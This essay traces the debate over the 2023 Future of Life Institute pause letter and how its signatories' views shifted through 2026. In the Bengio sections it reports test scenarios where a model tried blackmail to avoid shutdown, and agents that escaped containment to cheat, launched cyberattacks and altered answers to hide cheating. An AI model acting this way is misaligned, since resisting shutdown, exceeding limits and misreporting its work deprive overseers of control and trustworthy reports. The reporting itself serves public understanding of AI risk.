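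DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls for attention to companies that are exploiting workers, centralising power and increasing inequality. It recommends that regulators focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Other academics made related complaints. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed that AI posed risks involving misinformation, work and safety, but not in the way FLI implied. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose research FLI had also cited, took existential threats seriously. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make them worse, and that the AI already in use could influence decisions about nuclear war or climate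 change.

### Did the replies answer them?

Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't justify citing the four here, because the sentence refers to AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase they rejected. They could agree that language models pose serious risks without accepting that description.

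The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to the charge of hype in its FAQ, saying that existing systems were already "human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". This is a more modest claim than the one in the letter, because a machine can outperform people at a task without being considered a mind, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. FLI added that working on present harms did not exclude working on future ones, and it acknowledged that not all its signatories fully agreed with it.

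Marcus was blunter, complaining in a post after the statement came out that the four authors "went for blood rather than seeking common ground". He accepted that exploitation was a legitimate and important cause, but objected to making it "the focus" at the expense of misinformation and cybercrime. He reasoned that Gebru and Bender could hardly want OpenAI to build GPT-5, given their criticism of language models, so they had missed a chance to oppose it. He compared the quarrel to cancer researchers belittling people who work on car safety.

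He again conceded that the letter contained hype about AGI, and said he had accepted that part reluctantly. By the time he saw the text, FLI had finalised it and about thirty prominent people had signed. He would have preferred a temporary ban on wide deployment, which he had proposed a month earlier with the Canadian politician Michelle Rempel Garner. He now added that he had never thought the moratorium had a realistic chance.

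Marcus's comparison misses part of the objection. A cancer researcher loses nothing by supporting car safety, but the four authors believed the letter's language was itself harmful. If they were right, signing it for the sake of a coalition would have helped spread the harm. Marcus could have argued that the damage was small compared with the benefit of acting together, and his signature suggests he thought so, but he did not make that case against them directly.

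He was right that the two sides had a lot in common. Winfield told the MIT students he was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, who reviewed disturbing material for a fraction of a normal Meta salary and got no psychological support. Reiner thought a handful of companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, considered it dangerous to make chatbots seem human. Barto and Winfield were also blaming the builders when they complained about bad engineering.

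This overlap is good evidence against the assumption that the professors who signed believed an apocalypse was approaching, but it does not answer the complaint about the letter's wording. Someone who read about "powerful digital minds" in March 2023 could not have known that Vardi disagreed with almost every line. If anything, the interviews support the critics, because FLI's language did not represent the views of many signatories whose names gave the letter authority.

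Some people who were more worried about extinction also disliked the mixture of fears. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who welcomed the letter, wished that FLI had not grouped propaganda and job losses with the loss of human control, since they "require very different approaches". He was confident that FLI had done so deliberately, because a pause in training was the only readily available step that would prepare for both. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson wrote that it was consistent for people to want a halt if they believed AI could become to humans what humans are to orangutans. He was "deeply confused" by signatories who did not believe this.

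By late 2026, AI systems match or outdo skilled professionals at much of programming and mathematics, which settles part of the dispute over "human-competitive" AI. FLI's claim about tasks has held up well as a forecast, though this does not prove that the phrase fitted GPT-4. Nor does it change the argument about responsibility, because a system can outperform a mathematician without being sentient, and its maker is still answerable for what it does. Gebru has continued to criticise the industry's attitude to the people it is supposed to serve. In a later interview with Navaroli, in *Through to Thriving*, she described an unspoken rule in technology that people must change themselves before a tool can improve their lives.

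## How have the signatories' views changed since 2023?

Yoshua Bengio has changed his mind more than any other well-known professor who signed. In April 2023 he worried mainly about people using AI for political manipulation. By late 2026 he had founded a non-profit to build AI that stays under human control, and was urging researchers to leave the leading companies. Stuart Russell has repeated his 2023 argument with more urgency. Gary Marcus still wants a pause but has turned against campaigners who warn of extinction. John Hopfield seems to have first explained his fears in October 2024, so it is hard to say whether they had changed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now wants a prohibition on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Several professors who signed the pause letter have also signed that demand.

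### Why Bengio came to fear losing control

Bengio wrote in the post explaining his signature that political manipulation was easy to predict, unlike the longer-term risk of systems that do harm despite their programmers' intentions. By the end of May 2023 he had also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists Russell, Andrew Barto and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories. The statement was easier for the executives to sign than the pause letter because it did not call for them to stop anything.

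In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published that August, Bengio described how his view had changed. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about losing control of superhuman AI, but he carried on with his research because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, and in GPT-4 he saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing.

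Bengio was struck by how little the developers had probably changed. They seemed to have used more computing power and longer training or better data, not new principles. He had also spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Two further arguments made the shorter timescale alarming to Bengio. The first, from Geoffrey Hinton, was that machines that matched human intelligence would soon exceed it, because computers can copy what they have learned to one another far faster than people can through speech, which carries only about 39 bits per second. The second came from Bengio's reading on AI safety, which convinced him that nobody yet knew how to build a controllable AI agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by taking actions. With programs such as Auto-GPT, people could already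 easily turn a chatbot into an agent.

Bengio did not need to adopt longtermism to reach this conclusion. He already weighed each risk by its size and probability, and if human-level AI might arrive within five years, he had to give loss of control much more weight. His range of dates was a personal judgement, and he warned that biases probably still affected his thinking. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry.

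He also gave personal reasons, writing in August about his 20-month-old grandchild and how painful it was to think that his life's work might do great harm. In October 2026 he gave a harsher account, saying he had fallen into motivated reasoning and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

Since 2023, Yoshua Bengio's evidence has shifted from arguments about future machines to the behaviour of existing ones. In November 2023, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he became chair of what is now the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, and said he was responding to evidence of deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation in leading models. That October, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his warning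 that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could bring human extinction closer. At the launch of the 2026 safety report, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*The ball is in policymakers' hands*).

Some of this evidence came from artificial tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail engineers in some test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Such tests show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use. By September 2026 Bengio had stronger evidence. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he described AI agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating.

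### Bengio's renewed optimism

Bengio named three global threats in that speech: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He had feared the first two when he signed the pause letter. He told the Security Council that developers should have to convince outside experts that training or deploying a system is safe before they do it. This requirement adds an important condition on training to Russell's burden of proof, so it also covers a model that escapes or causes harm before its release. Bengio also wanted licences, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents.

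Yoshua Bengio has become more hopeful about a technical solution, though his warnings have also grown stronger. Under the approach Fortune described in January 2026, LawZero would first build a model with no agenda that only makes honest predictions about how the world works. Developers could then build more capable systems on top of it, or use it to check what other companies' agents are doing. A model with no aims of its own should have no motive to deceive anyone or resist a shutdown. But the leading companies are investing in agents, and a safe alternative would help much less if it arrived after dangerous agents or could not match their abilities.

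In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had "trained on my work". He accepted that staff had good reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. In July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking for means to slow development.

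Bengio's advice could backfire if the most careful people left and the companies carried on without them. It was also a recruitment appeal, as he wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked time "and people like you". He said he had never been more confident of a path to AI that remains under human control, and that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. This improves the project's prospects, since Fortune (2025) had reported only $30 million at its launch, from donors including FLI. But the funding is not evidence that the method works, and Bengio is hardly a neutral judge of his own organisation.

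Bengio's faith in regulation has weakened. In 2023 he hoped that governments would act in time, and he saw the control of nuclear weapons as a model. In the October article he did not think sufficient regulation was on track, and he recalled that the 1946 American plan for international control of the atomic bomb had collapsed within a year. He has not given up on law, however. Five days later, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported that he had signed a new open letter, which also called for AI security breaches to be made public. In late November he told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that the danger was still getting closer.

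### FLI replaces the pause with a prohibition

FLI's leaders drew a different lesson from the letter. In *The Pause Letter*, a review on its first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) acknowledged that the companies had not paused and wrote, "If anything they have sped up." Governments had done more than the companies, so he did not call the letter a failure. US President Joe Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. Aguirre did not show that the letter had caused any of this, and ChatGPT's arrival had given governments enough reason to act.

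The review also shows a change in FLI's view of the companies. In 2023 FLI had said that laboratory leaders would like a pause but felt pressure to continue. A year later Aguirre wrote that they were committed mainly to speed and competitive advantage, so lawmakers would have to impose safety. He suggested developing narrower, controllable systems for specific problems instead of ever more powerful general ones.

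FLI launched a new statement on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it that day. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), contains the full demand but has a later date on the institute's website.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
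|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until two conditions are met |
| What would have to happen first | No fixed test for ending the pause, though laboratories were to agree safety protocols | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
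| Who should act | Laboratories, then governments if the laboratories did not | The statement names nobody |

The six-month pause would have immediately stopped the next generation of models, regardless of their capabilities. The new demand for a prohibition is narrower, since companies could keep building more capable systems below the level of superintelligence, but it is also much stronger because the prohibition could last for decades.

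A ban on superintelligence would also be hard to enforce for systems close to the limit. Aguirre pointed out in 2024 that developers do not know what the next generation of AI can do until they have built it. A company could therefore accidentally build a banned system, unless regulators set the limit well below superintelligence. This matters more now that AI outperforms skilled professionals in several fields.

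Critics of the 2023 letter had complained about its undefined terms, and Max Tegmark has since defended leaving the details open. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tegmark wrote that one of the main goals of the 2025 statement was to raise awareness. Lawmakers could settle the exact wording of laws and safety standards later, he wrote, once there was the political will for a ban. He had told Albergotti that the pause letter had much the same aim. Loose wording makes it easier for people who disagree to sign the same statement, but it also makes it unclear what they have agreed to.

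By September 2026, FLI had a more immediate target in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to an FLI notice, its policy director, Mark Brakel, wanted pressure on companies to limit it.

### Russell, Harari and Acemoglu sign again

Hardin's press release names at least four academics who signed the 2023 letter among the signatories of the new statement: Bengio, Russell, Yuval Noah Harari and Daron Acemoglu. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, also signed the new statement.

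Russell's reasons have hardly changed. He described the 2025 statement's demand as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say could cause extinction. He had similarly described the 2023 pause as a rule that developers must show a system is safe before releasing it. Both descriptions are milder than the texts he signed. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition, and its second condition for lifting it, public support, does not concern safety.

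Russell's warnings have become more urgent. In 2023 he was not too concerned about GPT-4 itself going rogue, although he signed the extinction statement that May. In June 2026 the German report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) reported his warning that humanity was losing control of the technology. Unlike Bengio, Russell had already made the case about losing control in his 2019 book, but he now thinks the danger is nearer.

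Harari's demands have expanded more than Russell's. In April 2023 he wanted to halt only the release of powerful AI tools. In 2025 he signed a demand to stop the development of superintelligence, which would restrict some research too. His reasoning was similar to before. He had earlier called language the operating system of human culture, and he now said superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization". He also thought superintelligence was unnecessary, because controllable tools could deliver AI's benefits more safely.

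Acemoglu is mainly concerned about AI's effect on work. In July 2026 he signed a statement by economists on steering AI to complement people. In Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), he argued that the pursuit of AGI was "in all but name" a plan to displace people from meaningful work. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution replied that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu shares the concern behind the pause letter's question about automating away fulfilling jobs, so he can support FLI's campaigns without agreeing with Bengio about the greatest danger.

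### Hopfield and Barto

Hopfield gave his fullest explanation on 8 October 2024, the day he and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics. CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024) reports that Hopfield, then 91, spoke to a gathering at Princeton by video link from Britain. He said he had lived through the rise of biological engineering and nuclear physics and was used to powerful technologies that could do both good and harm. He said AI unnerved him because he did not understand it well enough to know its limits.

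Hopfield argued from physics that when many simple parts interact, the whole can have properties that nobody would predict from the parts, so an unwanted property may be "lying hidden in the works". He compared this to ice-nine, a crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Its inventors want to help soldiers cope with mud, but it freezes the world's oceans and brings down civilisation. The comparison illustrates how a solution to a small problem could cause a disaster, but it is not evidence of how likely that is.

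Hopfield proposed research into how these systems work, which FLI had also asked for in 2023. These remarks are consistent with his signing the letter, but he made them eighteen months later and may have signed for other reasons. He does not seem to have been among the first signatories of the superintelligence statement. FLI counted five Nobel laureates at the launch, naming Hinton, Acemoglu, Frank Wilczek, John Mather and Beatrice Fihn.

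Barto's comparison with an untested bridge sounded like a complaint about bad engineering, but within weeks he had signed the extinction statement. He evidently worried about both careless engineering and extinction, which complicates the picture from the MIT interviews.

### Marcus turns on the "Doomers"

Marcus refused to sign that warning. In May 2023 he had explained his support for the pause letter in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, writing that he had meant people should slow down and concentrate on making AI trustworthy. He also proposed a neutral international agency for AI. In June he told AFP, in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown': AI sage Gary Marcus*, that it was fair to ask people who believed in existential risk why they were working on AI at all. He took more seriously the danger that someone might use AI to manipulate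 markets, leading Americans to wrongly blame Russia, and that the quarrel might escalate into nuclear war.

Marcus's view of the risks had changed little by 9 September 2026. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) put the probability of extinction low and the probability of dystopia high. He argued that people are too widespread, diverse and resilient for machines to wipe them all out, but that AI could still help cause pandemics, wars or the destruction of critical infrastructure. He still attributed the risks to AI's unreliability rather than to excessive intelligence. AI had become far more capable since 2023, and he acknowledged that LLMs were often "spectacularly correct", but he did not think this made them safe to connect to the internet.

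He now wants more drastic action than he did in 2023, when he would have preferred a temporary ban on wide deployment to the letter's halt on training. He wants companies to pause building, "or at least deploying", AI that they cannot make trustworthy, and he calls for a public boycott because he has lost faith in the US government. He had been optimistic when he testified to the Senate in 2023, but nothing substantial had come to a vote. He answered the objection that China would carry on by saying it was time to make a deal with China. He opposes a permanent ban on AI or superintelligence and would end the boycott if the laboratories reformed.

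The next day, Marcus (2026) criticised the movement behind the pause letter in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, listing the letter among the publicity successes of people he calls "Doomers". He argued that a decade of their warnings had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone said AI would kill everyone. Marcus did not withdraw his signature, but of the professors discussed here he has come closest to regretting what the letter helped to do.

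Marcus's claim about investors is hard to test. A warning that AI could end the world implies that AI is powerful, but investors also had customers, revenue and rapid technical progress to consider. The claim is still striking coming from Marcus, because in 2023 he accepted the letter's hype for the sake of a coalition and rebuked Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors for refusing to do so. They had warned that such language would help the companies that build AI, and he now says much the same.
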